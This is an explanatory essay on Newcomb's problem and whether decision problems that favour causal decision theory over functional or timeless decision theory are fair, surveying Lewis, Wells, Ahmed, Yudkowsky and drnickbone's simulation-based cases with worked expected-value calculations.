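# Unfair decision problems that favour causal decision theory, and whether they are realistic

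## Newcomb's problem and what three theories advise

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she knows what she wants but is uncertain about the world. Its leading theories share the rule of maximising expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the option with the largest total. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. This difference seldom matters in everyday choices, but it does when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs according to the prediction. The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969.

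Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects are best in expectation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone computes it. They defend FDT largely on the grounds that its followers leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars, while followers of CDT leave with a thousand. Critics have responded with problems in which the one-boxer loses money or dies. Defenders of FDT reply that those problems are unfair, or that nobody will ever meet one.

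### The problem and the sums

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases, has already forecast her choice and left. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if the forecast was that she would one-box, and otherwise left it empty.

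| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares let dollars stand for utility, so a follower of any of the theories wants the highest expected number of dollars.

A follower of EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act. If she learned that she had taken one box, she would be 99% confident that the box was full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 in one place, which must be a slip, since they give $990,000 a few pages later.) If she learned that she had taken both, she would be only 1% confident that the box was full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. With these payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. These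 calculations assume that the agent is not already certain what she will do. If she gives two-boxing a probability of zero, she has no probabilities conditional on two-boxing, and EDT cannot compare the two acts.

A follower of CDT reasons that the predictor has already acted, so her choice cannot change what is in box B. She therefore assigns the same probability p to box B being full whichever option she takes. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. At p = 0.01 the values are $10,000 and $11,000, and at p = 0.99 they are $990,000 and $991,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every p, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this argument too and has usually left box B empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

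FDT gives the same two expected payoffs as EDT but calculates them differently. An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure, given this problem, had the output "one box" or "both boxes". If the output is "one box", she takes one box and there is a 99% probability that the predictor foresaw it, so her expected payoff is $990,000. If the output is "both boxes", the predictor very probably foresaw that too, and her expected payoff is only $11,000, so she takes one box.

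In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, V is the value of the outcome and E is an expectation. EDT maximises E(V | act = a), the expected value given that the agent does a. CDT maximises E(V | do(act = a)). The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act by hand, changing whatever the act causes and leaving all else as it was. FDT maximises E(V | do(output of the decision procedure = a)), which applies the operator to the procedure's output instead of the act. The act does not cause the forecast, but defenders of FDT claim that the procedure's output determines it.

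### Two calculators

The claim does not require anything to travel backwards in time. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, because both depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for this relation between things that depend on the output of the same function.

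On their account, the predictor's model of the agent is something like the second calculator. The model may be a mental picture, a page of notes or a computer simulation, and the predictor uses it to work out what the agent's way of deciding yields when applied to these two boxes. Later the agent works out the same thing. A flaw in the model can make the two results differ, just as a cosmic ray can upset a calculator, so the predictor may be 99% accurate rather than 100%. The possibility of error weakens the link between the two results but does not remove it.

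Correlation alone does not make one thing depend on another. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. FDT and EDT treat such correlations differently. The usual illustration is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer $1,000,000. Apart from the labels, the conditional probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so a follower of EDT gives up smoking for the same reason that she takes one box. Followers of CDT and FDT both smoke, because the lesion is not a model of anybody's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares think the story is badly confused, because it requires an agent who is ignorant of her own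 desires, but they keep it for its place in the history of the subject.

FDT therefore does not always advise taking one box. Suppose the predictor bases her forecast on the agent's nationality, because Scots have been found to tend to one-box and the English to two-box. The philosopher William MacAskill put this case to FDT's defenders. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that a follower of FDT should take both boxes here, as a follower of CDT would, because the predictor is not running anything like the agent's algorithm and her forecast does not depend on it.

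FDT requires an agent to reason about mathematical impossibilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for this. A procedure that in fact outputs "one box" could no more have output "both boxes" than 6288 + 1048 could have equalled 3159. To weigh the option she will not take, the agent must work out what else would be different if such an impossibility were true. Yudkowsky and Soares give her a ready-made diagram of what depends on what, and say that deriving such a diagram from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. In Newcomb's problem, the description of the predictor more or less supplies the diagram. With a vaguer predictor, it may be hard to tell what FDT recommends.

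### Judging an act and judging a disposition

A disposition is what an agent would do in a given situation, whether or not the situation ever arises. Followers of CDT agree that a disposition to one-box is worth having. If they were offered a binding contract to take one box before the predictor made her forecast, they would sign, because signing would affect the forecast and raise their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* treats this as something both sides accept. But followers of CDT deny that the same reasoning still applies once the predictor has left. By then only the act remains to be evaluated, and leaving the $1,000 behind gains them nothing.

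The two standards differ most when both boxes are transparent. The predictor now fills box B only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave box A behind. If the agent sees the million, followers of CDT and of EDT both take everything, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and the act can't be evidence about contents the agent already knows. A follower of FDT still takes only box B, because her calculation gives weight to the chance of an empty box even though she is looking at a full one. The calculation assumes that she would take both boxes if she found box B empty. If her procedure's output on seeing a full box B is "one box", she has a 99% chance of finding box B full, and the expected value is $990,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If the output is "both boxes", she has a 1% chance of finding it full, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000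 = $11,000.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of FDT, thinks taking one box is the wrong answer. He argues that the rational agent takes both boxes because she is then certain to have $1,000 more. In his view, it is just a fact about the set-up that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd to call a theory correct when its followers do worse. They argue that we would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter had adopted FDT, and that if a rival theory were correct, it would be strange to have to hide its textbooks from her.

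A reader's comment under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a forum post defending FDT, suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. On this view, CDT is about which action is most rational in a particular situation, and FDT is about which decision algorithm is most rational across all situations. If so, comparing winnings is directly relevant to the question about algorithms but only indirectly relevant to the question about actions. Most defenders of FDT would reject this division, because they think the winnings are the reason to choose one action over another.

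### Making one-boxing fatal

If decision theories are judged by their results, a critic of FDT needs a case in which one-boxers do badly. The crudest attempt is to threaten them. Suppose the predictor announces beforehand that she will kill anyone who takes only box B, and the problem is otherwise unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares elsewhere price an agent's death at $1,000,000. For followers of FDT and EDT, one-boxing is now worth $990,000 − $1,000,000 = −$10,000, while two-boxing is still worth $11,000. For a follower of CDT, the advantage of two-boxing grows from $1,000 to $1,001,000. Followers of all three theories therefore take both boxes. The predictor has most likely foreseen this and left box B empty, so each of them most likely leaves alive with $1,000.

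So the theories give the same advice when the penalty for one-boxing is announced. FDT recommends one-boxing only when that output has the best consequences, and the threat changes which output does. Another comment under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* makes the general point that FDT recommends two-boxing in a situation designed to make one-boxing obviously bad.

This variant is only an illustration. *Newcomb Variant* (lsusr, 2023) describes a puzzle that instead punishes the agent who opens both boxes. The predictor puts $100 in each of two boxes if she forecasts that the agent, after opening the first and finding $100, will leave the second shut. Otherwise she leaves both empty. The agent opens the first box and finds $100. According to the solution in *Newcomb Variant*, the agent should stop there. An agent who would go on to open the second box can see $100 only inside the predictor's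 simulation of her, and opening that box ends the simulation and kills her.

The critic can strengthen the objection by keeping the penalty secret. One forum commenter imagined a game in which the organisers tell the players that they are facing Newcomb's problem but do not mention that all millionaires will be murdered. Followers of FDT and EDT take one box, and 99 in 100 of them become millionaires and are killed. Followers of CDT take both boxes, and only the 1 in 100 whom the predictor misjudged are killed. Two-boxers do better in this game by any standard. But they took both boxes to get an extra $1,000, as they would have done if there had been no murderers, and not to avoid being killed. If the organisers had told the truth, followers of all three theories would have taken both boxes, because a million dollars is worthless to someone who will be killed for having it.

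It is hard to hold this against FDT in particular, because false information can make the follower of any theory choose badly. In a still simpler example, also from the comments under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, someone tells the agent that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing. A follower of "Bad Decision Theory", whose one rule is to do the opposite of what CDT recommends, chooses B and gets $10.

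In other cases, the agent is correctly informed. The critic can attach the penalty to something other than the present choice, such as the theory the agent holds or what she would do in a different problem. In Newcomb's Revenge, which Schwarz describes, agents disposed to two-box do better than agents disposed to one-box, and he considers the case no more far-fetched than Newcomb's problem. The critic can also put the agent in a situation that arises only when the predictor has made a very rare mistake. MacAskill does this in Bomb, where the choice that FDT recommends burns the agent to death. These cases are more serious than the secret murderers because an agent who knows all the facts can still lose.

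Defenders of FDT cannot consistently object to a problem just because it is constructed, since they use constructed problems themselves. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a journal article that argues for FDT, looks for problems that should be "uncontroversially fatal" to CDT and EDT. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe two scenarios in which a follower of CDT voluntarily loses money. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that someone can always design a problem to punish the followers of a given theory, including FDT. They claim superiority only in problems they call fair, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and only her behaviour in the problem affects the outcome. Yet their best-known argument against CDT also uses a constructed problem, Newcomb's, in which followers of CDT end up $999,000 poorer than followers of FDT. This raises the question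 of when losing in a constructed problem counts against a theory.

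## The complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, from 1978

Followers of CDT were the first to complain that a decision problem was unfair, and their complaint was about Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, set out a version of CDT and considered the objection that one-boxers usually end up richer. They accepted this but argued that a predictor who can spot irrational people in advance, and who chooses to pay them handsomely, will make them rich. Their wealth is then a result of the predictor's policy and does not show that they chose well.

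David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, defended the same reply. One-boxers see the problem as a choice between a million and a thousand. Lewis answered that two-boxers never had that choice, because box B was already empty when they chose. The $1,000 they got was the most they could get. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" one-boxers, since she puts the million in place beforehand and their choice does not cause her to do so.

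### The argument from wealth

The taunt in Lewis's title leaves out some steps. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, supplies them, with EDT as the one-boxers' theory:

1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow EDT are richer on average than agents who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation of this is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. Therefore, in Newcomb's problem, EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.

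A defender of FDT could replace EDT with FDT throughout the argument. Two-boxers grant the first step, which follows from the description of the problem, but deny the second. Wells avoids the shorter argument that one-boxing is rational because it has the higher expected return. That return is the value EDT assigns to the act, so the shorter argument assumes what followers of CDT deny.

To show how the second step can fail, Wells describes a game called Bluecomb. It uses the boxes from Newcomb's problem, but they are filled by an observer who looked at the agent yesterday and put in the million if he judged that the agent had blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually makes $1,000. Blue is far richer despite leaving $1,000 behind every month, and Green could not have done better. Schwarz makes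 the same point with a dinner whose host lets known followers of CDT order from a five-star menu but offers known followers of EDT rotten rat meat or stale bread. The first group eats better, but that is not evidence for CDT.

Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills box B for agents with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. In his view, this property plays the same role as blue eyes. The comparison is weaker against FDT. If the property merely tends to accompany one-boxing, as being Scottish does in MacAskill's example, FDT also recommends taking both boxes. If the scan lets the predictor work out the output of the agent's decision procedure, defenders of FDT will say that the million depends on that output, which nobody would say about a reward for eye colour.

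Two-boxers can admit that they envy one-boxers. Yudkowsky quotes a 1999 dialogue by the philosopher James Joyce in which Irene has refused the $1,000 and become rich, while Rachel has taken it. Rachel concedes that she would have been better off as the type of person who refuses, but she still thinks she was right to take the money, given the type she is. She wishes she had had Irene's options, without having to approve of Irene's choice.

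The two-boxers' reply is somewhat stronger when the agent can look inside box B. In Wells's Viewcomb, she may look for free before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of EDT knows that she would take both boxes after looking, whatever she saw, and that taking both would be a sign that box B was empty. With a 90% accurate predictor, she will pay up to $799,000 not to look. Someone who looks and takes only box B whatever she sees does better still, because she finds the million just as often without paying the fee. Wells calls this insane, since it means leaving $1,000 behind even after seeing that box B is empty. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a two-boxer named Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they have. By this measure, a one-boxer gets no credit for a million that was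 already in the box.

### Lewis's standoff

Lewis did not claim to have refuted the one-boxers, but he asked whether they must at least admit that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded with regret that they need not. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on she will leave a million only when she expects the agent to make the choice that EDT condemns.

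Let p be the agent's probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, and q her probability that it is there given that she takes both. EDT recommends one-boxing if p is greater than q + 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1 million.

- If p is greater than q + 0.001, EDT condemns two-boxing. The predictor therefore rewards two-boxing, so p should be near 0 and q near 1.
- If p is less than q + 0.001, EDT condemns one-boxing. The predictor therefore rewards one-boxing, so p should be near 1 and q near 0.
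- If p equals q + 0.001, EDT condemns neither act. The predictor then never leaves a million, so p and q should both be 0.

Each case contradicts itself, so no predictor could carry out the announced policy of rewarding choices that EDT considers irrational. If she announces a large enough reward for a choice, EDT recommends that choice. The same is not true of CDT, whose followers keep taking both boxes even though they know that the predictor pays people for taking one. Lewis therefore called the dispute a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its view of what the one-boxers' wealth proves. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also argues that the argument from wealth does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

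Lewis's proof also applies to FDT if the predictor works from a model of the agent's decision procedure. An announced reward for two-boxing would change what FDT recommends, just as the announced threat to kill one-boxers did. A critic who wants a problem in which followers of FDT do worse on average than other people therefore needs a predictor who responds to something other than each agent's own choice in that problem.

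### The alphabetical agent

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, agreed with the two-boxers that someone can rig a problem so that sensible people lose. In his example, the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence shows a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000. It will kill her daughter unless she follows the rule of choosing whichever box comes first alphabetically. Taking box A in order to save the child will not work, because the superintelligence reads her thoughts and accepts no reasoning about consequences. In a gentler version, box A is opaque and contains $1 million only if the predictor expects her to choose alphabetically. People who choose alphabetically reliably do better than people who maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky does not conclude that they are more rational, because the predictor is prejudiced in favour of their method.

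Yudkowsky denies that Newcomb's predictor has any such prejudice. The predictor fills box B for anyone who will take only box B, including an agent who chooses it by alphabetical order. To make the difference precise, he asks which facts about an agent may help determine the agent's payoff.

In an action-determined problem, the mechanism depends on no property of the agent "except an action the agent has already actually taken". In a decision-determined problem, it can also depend on her decision-type, which Yudkowsky defines as "what sort of choice the agent makes on decision D". D must be a decision she faces earlier or later in the same problem. The mechanism can involve chance, but it cannot depend on her genes, her name, her reasoning or anything else about her.

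| Problem | Facts about the agent that affect the payoff | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons that pay $1,000 and $10,000 | Which button she has pressed | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem | Whether she is someone who takes one box or both | No | Yes |
| Alphabetical Box | The rule by which she chooses | No | No |
| Bluecomb | Her eye colour, and which boxes she takes | No | No |

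A record of past payoffs does not show whether a problem is decision-determined. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who has taken the first was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken the second was ill for a month. People with a certain gene would be ill for only a day after the second vaccine, but none of them happens to have taken it. Everyone who made the same choice has had the same outcome, yet the problem is not decision-determined, because the outcome also depends on the gene. Conversely, Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time is decision-determined, even though people who make the same choice will sometimes get different payoffs. Nozick's original version is not decision-determined, because his predictor leaves box B empty for anyone she expects to decide by tossing a coin. The restriction on D also excludes predictors who reward agents for what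 they would do in some other problem, which critics of FDT have since used in their examples. Yudkowsky and Soares later stated much the same requirement informally as their condition for a fair problem.

If an agent knows how a decision-determined problem works, she can find the decision-type with the best expected payoff and make that decision. Yudkowsky calls an agent who always does this Gloria, and nobody can systematically outperform her on such problems. A follower of CDT chooses as well as Gloria when the problem is action-determined, but in Newcomb's problem he can match her only if he binds himself before the predictor forecasts his choice.

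These definitions answer the charge that the predictor punishes people for following CDT. They are less effective against Rachel, who can accept them all and still say that her decision-type, like her genes, was settled before she reached the boxes. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison fails, because the only thing Rachel wishes were different about herself is which boxes she takes. The definitions do not resolve the original disagreement about whether that gives her a reason to take one box after the predictor has left.

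Yudkowsky also thinks it misleading to say that predictors reward irrationality, since a predictor may have ordinary motives. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds a stranger stranded in the desert. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue will cost the driver $20 in food and petrol, and he wants $100 for it once they reach town. The driver is selfish and a good judge of character, so he leaves behind anyone who would refuse to pay after being rescued. He wants the $80 profit and does not care how the stranger makes decisions.

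### Wells's equal opportunities

Wells agrees with Lewis about Newcomb's problem but thinks that wealth can sometimes be evidence of good choices. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and the agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buyers lose $2,000 a round on average, while those who take it for free gain $1,000. The buyers are poorer because they choose badly, since everyone faces the same odds. Wells accepts a comparison of wealth only if the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed. To turn the argument from wealth against EDT, he needs a case where followers of EDT and CDT have that equal opportunity but still behave differently.

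Frank Arntzenius had attempted something similar in 2008 with bets on baseball. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, the agent must either risk $2 on the Yankees to win $1 or risk $1 on the Red Sox to win $2. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win. If she follows EDT and hears that she will win, she prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average, while someone who always bet on the Yankees would gain 70 cents.

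In *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, Ahmed and Price (2012) objected that the example is subtly incoherent, and Wells agrees that it fails. Among people told they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox do better, and the same is true among people told they will lose. Betting on the Red Sox looks worse only before the predictor has spoken, when EDT does not recommend it.

Wells's own case, Newcomb Coin Toss, adds a predictor and a light to the game with the cheque and the invoice. It runs as follows:

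1. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either the cheque or the invoice in the box.
2. The predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box. If it contains the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free, she turns the light on. If it contains the invoice and she expects the agent to buy it, she turns the light off. Otherwise she tosses a fair coin to decide.
3. The agent either looks at the light for free or pays $2,000 to choose without looking.
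4. The agent takes the box for free or buys it for $3,000.

| What the agent does | Payoff with the cheque | Payoff with the invoice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, then takes the box for free | $6,000 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |
| Looks, then buys the box | $3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |
| Pays the fee, then takes the box for free | $4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |
| Pays the fee, then buys the box | $1,000 | −$9,000 | −$4,000 |

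A follower of causal decision theory never buys the box, because taking it for free leaves her $3,000 better off than buying it would, whatever it contains. She has no reason to pay the fee either, so she gains $1,000 a round on average.

A follower of EDT gets into trouble if she looks at the light. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If she buys, the predictor expected her to, and would have turned the light off if the box had contained the invoice. Buying therefore indicates a certain gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and is worth about $2,667. Now suppose the light is off. Taking the box for free indicates a certain invoice and a loss of $4,000, while buying leaves a one-in-three chance of the cheque and is worth about −$3,667. So she buys in either case.

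She can foresee this before she looks, and she wants to avoid it because buying loses $2,000 on average. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. Wells shows that she does the same if the predictor is only 99% accurate. The coin settles what is in the box before the predictor arrives, so he concludes that the follower of EDT had the same opportunities as the follower of CDT and is poorer because of her own decisions.

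A defender of EDT could reply that the follower of EDT is poorer only because she cannot bind herself to look at the light and then take the box for free. Wells answers that the follower of CDT cannot bind herself either, so this inability does not explain why one makes money and the other loses it.

Ahmed (2019) replied to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, also published in *Mind*. He denies that Wells has presented a decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having the same opportunities. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He also presents another case, in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities but end up worse off.

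The averages in the table are correct for the game as Wells tells it, so the dispute seems to be about whether his story describes a single problem. The comparison between agents depends on when one makes it. At the start, every agent has an even chance of having the cheque. Once the light is on, an agent whom a perfect predictor expected to buy is certain to have the cheque, while an agent whom she expected to take the box for free has only a two-in-three chance of having it.

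Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, also argues against the excuse that two-boxers never had an opportunity to get the million. Ahmed compares their position with Frankfurt cases, thought experiments named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone stands ready to force an agent's choice but never has to, because the agent makes the desired choice unprompted. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that the agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this cannot use lack of opportunity to defend two-boxing.

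### What FDT recommends in Wells's case

Wells compares only EDT and CDT, so the following extension to FDT is original to this report. A follower of FDT considers everything her procedure's output affects, which here means the forecast and, through it, the light. The output does not affect the distributor's coin, so the chance of the cheque is one half whatever the output is. The averages in the table are therefore also FDT's expected values, and the best plan is to look and then take the box for free. Planning to buy only if the light is on, or only if it is off, is worse because every purchase costs $3,000 and no plan improves what is in the box. She gains $1,000 a round on average, like the follower of CDT.

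As with the transparent boxes, this result depends on her evaluating the whole plan, including what she would do if the light were different. If she took the light as given and then asked what each output implied about the box, she would buy it for the same reason as the follower of EDT.

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis that followers of EDT irrationally manage the news. But they think Newcomb's problem does not prove this, since followers of FDT also take one box. In Wells's game, a follower of EDT pays $2,000 to avoid news and a follower of FDT does not, so someone who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem can still do well in this game.

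Wells's condition does little to help decide between FDT and CDT. In a single choice, the two theories can disagree only if the circumstances in which the agent chooses depend on her output, as the contents of box B do. Wells would count the resulting difference in circumstances as an unequal opportunity. If each circumstance is just as likely whatever her output is, the two theories assign the same expected value to every act, and neither theory's followers can be predictably richer.

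## Problems built around a simulation of the one-boxer, 2012

In Wells's game, followers of FDT would earn as much as followers of CDT. Seven years before he published it, a contributor to the internet forum LessWrong who writes as drnickbone described problems in which such one-boxers do worse than followers of CDT. These problems, set out in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), are aimed at timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky proposed in 2010. TDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem for the same reason as FDT, and a critic can turn the problems against FDT by replacing TDT with FDT in them.

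drnickbone begins with a problem called Discrimination. Box A holds $1,000 as usual. The predictor leaves box B empty if she detects that the agent runs TDT, and otherwise puts $1 million in it. A follower of TDT can do no better than take both boxes and leave with $1,000, while anyone else can leave with $1,001,000. drnickbone grants that this is unfair, because the contents of box B depend on the agent's theory and no choice of hers could change them. Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem excludes it, just as it excludes the Alphabetical Box.

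### Two problems that drnickbone calls fair

Problem 1 keeps the two boxes. The predictor, who has always told the truth, announces that before the agent entered the room, she simulated an agent who follows TDT facing this same problem. If the simulated agent took both boxes, the predictor left box B empty. If the simulated agent took only box B, she put $1 million in it. Box A holds $1,000 either way. The predictor does not say what the simulated agent did.

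A follower of TDT recognises that the simulation runs her own computation on her own problem, so her decision and the simulated one must agree. She therefore expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, and she takes one. A follower of CDT takes both, as in Newcomb's problem, but here box B is full and she leaves with $1,001,000. A follower of EDT can work out that the simulated agent took one box. Her own choice then gives her no further evidence about box B, so she takes both boxes too.

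| | Takes box B only | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Follower of CDT or EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Each agent picks the larger amount in her row. If TDT recommended two-boxing here, the simulated agent would have taken both boxes and the real one would get $1,000, so TDT gives its followers the best advice it can. They get less than followers of CDT because they never have the chance to get $1,001,000. Lewis made the same excuse for two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. drnickbone points out that a defender of TDT who complains that the predictor is rewarding irrationality is using the argument that followers of CDT use there.

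The difference in payoff between the two theories equals the amount in box A. If box A holds $999,999, a follower of TDT still takes only box B and gets $1 million, while everyone else leaves with $1,999,999, almost twice as much. Once box A holds more than $1 million, TDT recommends taking both boxes, so box B is empty for everyone and the difference disappears.

In Problem 2, the agent must take exactly one of ten numbered boxes. One contains $1 million and the others are empty. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and put the money in the box that the simulated agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, she used the lowest-numbered one.

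The money is in the box that a follower of TDT is least likely to choose, so her chance of winning is the smallest of the probabilities with which she chooses each box. The smallest of ten probabilities that add up to 1 is at most one tenth, so she wins at most 10% of the time. She reaches 10% by choosing evenly among the ten boxes, in which case they all tie and the money goes into box 1. Followers of CDT and EDT can work this out and win every time by taking box 1. With a hundred boxes, followers of TDT would win at most 1% of the time, and the others would still always win.

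This result depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the predictor broke ties at random, nobody could know where the money was, and every player would win 10% of the time. Choosing at random is an ordinary defence against being predicted, and one commenter compared it to choosing the combination of a safe.

drnickbone considers both problems at least as fair as Newcomb's, because the payoff depends on which boxes the agent takes and not on how she chose them. The predictor never examines the real agent at all. A record of actual games of Problem 1 would look like a choice between two buttons: everyone who took one box got $1,000,000, and everyone who took both got $1,001,000. The $1,000 in the table would never appear in the record, because followers of TDT never take both boxes.

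Commenters under *Problematic Problems for TDT* disagreed about whether Problem 1 meets Yudkowsky's definition. One thought that it does but still "acts like an unfair test", and another thought that it fails. The answer depends on what counts as dependence. Nothing about the real agent causally affects box B. But in the sense that matters to TDT, the contents of box B depend on TDT's output, which is the real agent's own decision only if she follows TDT. Defenders of TDT can hardly ignore this dependence, since it is their reason for taking one box. On their view, taking both boxes pays either $1,000 or $1,001,000 depending on the agent's theory, which Yudkowsky's definition does not allow.

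### Simulating a follower of CDT

The predictor could just as easily simulate a follower of CDT. In this version of Problem 1, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty. Followers of TDT and EDT can work this out, so they take both boxes too. Everyone leaves with $1,000, so followers of CDT do no worse than the rest, though all the players get about a million dollars less than in the original problem.

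This changes if a follower of CDT suspects that she is the simulated agent. One commenter imagined General Thud, who follows CDT and needs the money to buy weapons for a real army. If he is inside the simulation, his choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty. Let s be his probability that he is simulated. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 for the real army if he is simulated and loses $1,000 if he is not. He should therefore take one box if s × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $1,000, which means s must be above about 0.1%.

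The simulated general and the real one then both take one box, and the real one gets $1,000,000. A follower of TDT knows that the predictor simulated somebody else, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The general is now in the same position as the follower of TDT in Problem 1. A follower of CDT who cares only about money she herself will receive has no reason to think as the general does, because the simulated agent is never paid, so she still takes both boxes.

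If the simulated agent follows CDT, Problem 2 has no stable answer. If she concluded that the money was in any one box, she would take that box for certain, and the predictor would put the money elsewhere. If she chose evenly among the ten boxes, the tie-breaking rule would put the money in box 1, and she would then want to take box 1 for certain. In the comments, drnickbone considered several possible outcomes, including a calculation that never ends, but did not settle on one.

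In another variant, the predictor no longer appears to single out TDT. She tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails. As before, she puts $1 million in box B only if the simulated agent took one box. Box B is empty after heads, because CDT agents take both boxes. A TDT agent who takes one box finds it full after tails, so the agent gets 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 on average. If TDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty either way, and the agent would get $1,000.

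A follower of CDT takes both boxes and gets 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000 on average. (The comment that describes this variant mistakenly gives $500,500.) She is $1,000 ahead again, although the predictor was equally likely to simulate a follower of either theory.

A commenter replied that followers of CDT are still making a mistake, and merely pay less for it than followers of TDT do. To see this, suppose that the predictor tosses the coin between any two theories. A player's average payoff depends on what each of them recommends:

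| | The other theory recommends one box | The other theory recommends both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Her theory recommends one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Her theory recommends both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of either theory is $499,000 better off if her own theory recommends one-boxing, whatever the other recommends. If CDT recommended one-boxing, followers of both theories would get $1,000,000. Instead it recommends two-boxing, which costs its own followers $499,000 and followers of TDT $500,000. A follower of CDT will answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that the predictor has already acted.

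### Alice and Bob

In Problem 1, the predictor simulates "an agent running TDT", but many different programs could follow TDT. A commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined two of them, Alice and Bob, whose code is identical except for a comment that gives the program's name and has no effect on how it runs. Each can read its own code, and the predictor reveals that she simulated Alice.

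Alice finds that the simulated code matches her own exactly. Her decision must agree with the simulated one, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Bob finds a difference and concludes that he is not the simulated agent. He can work out that the simulated Alice took one box, so he takes both and gets $1,001,000, the same amount a follower of CDT would get.

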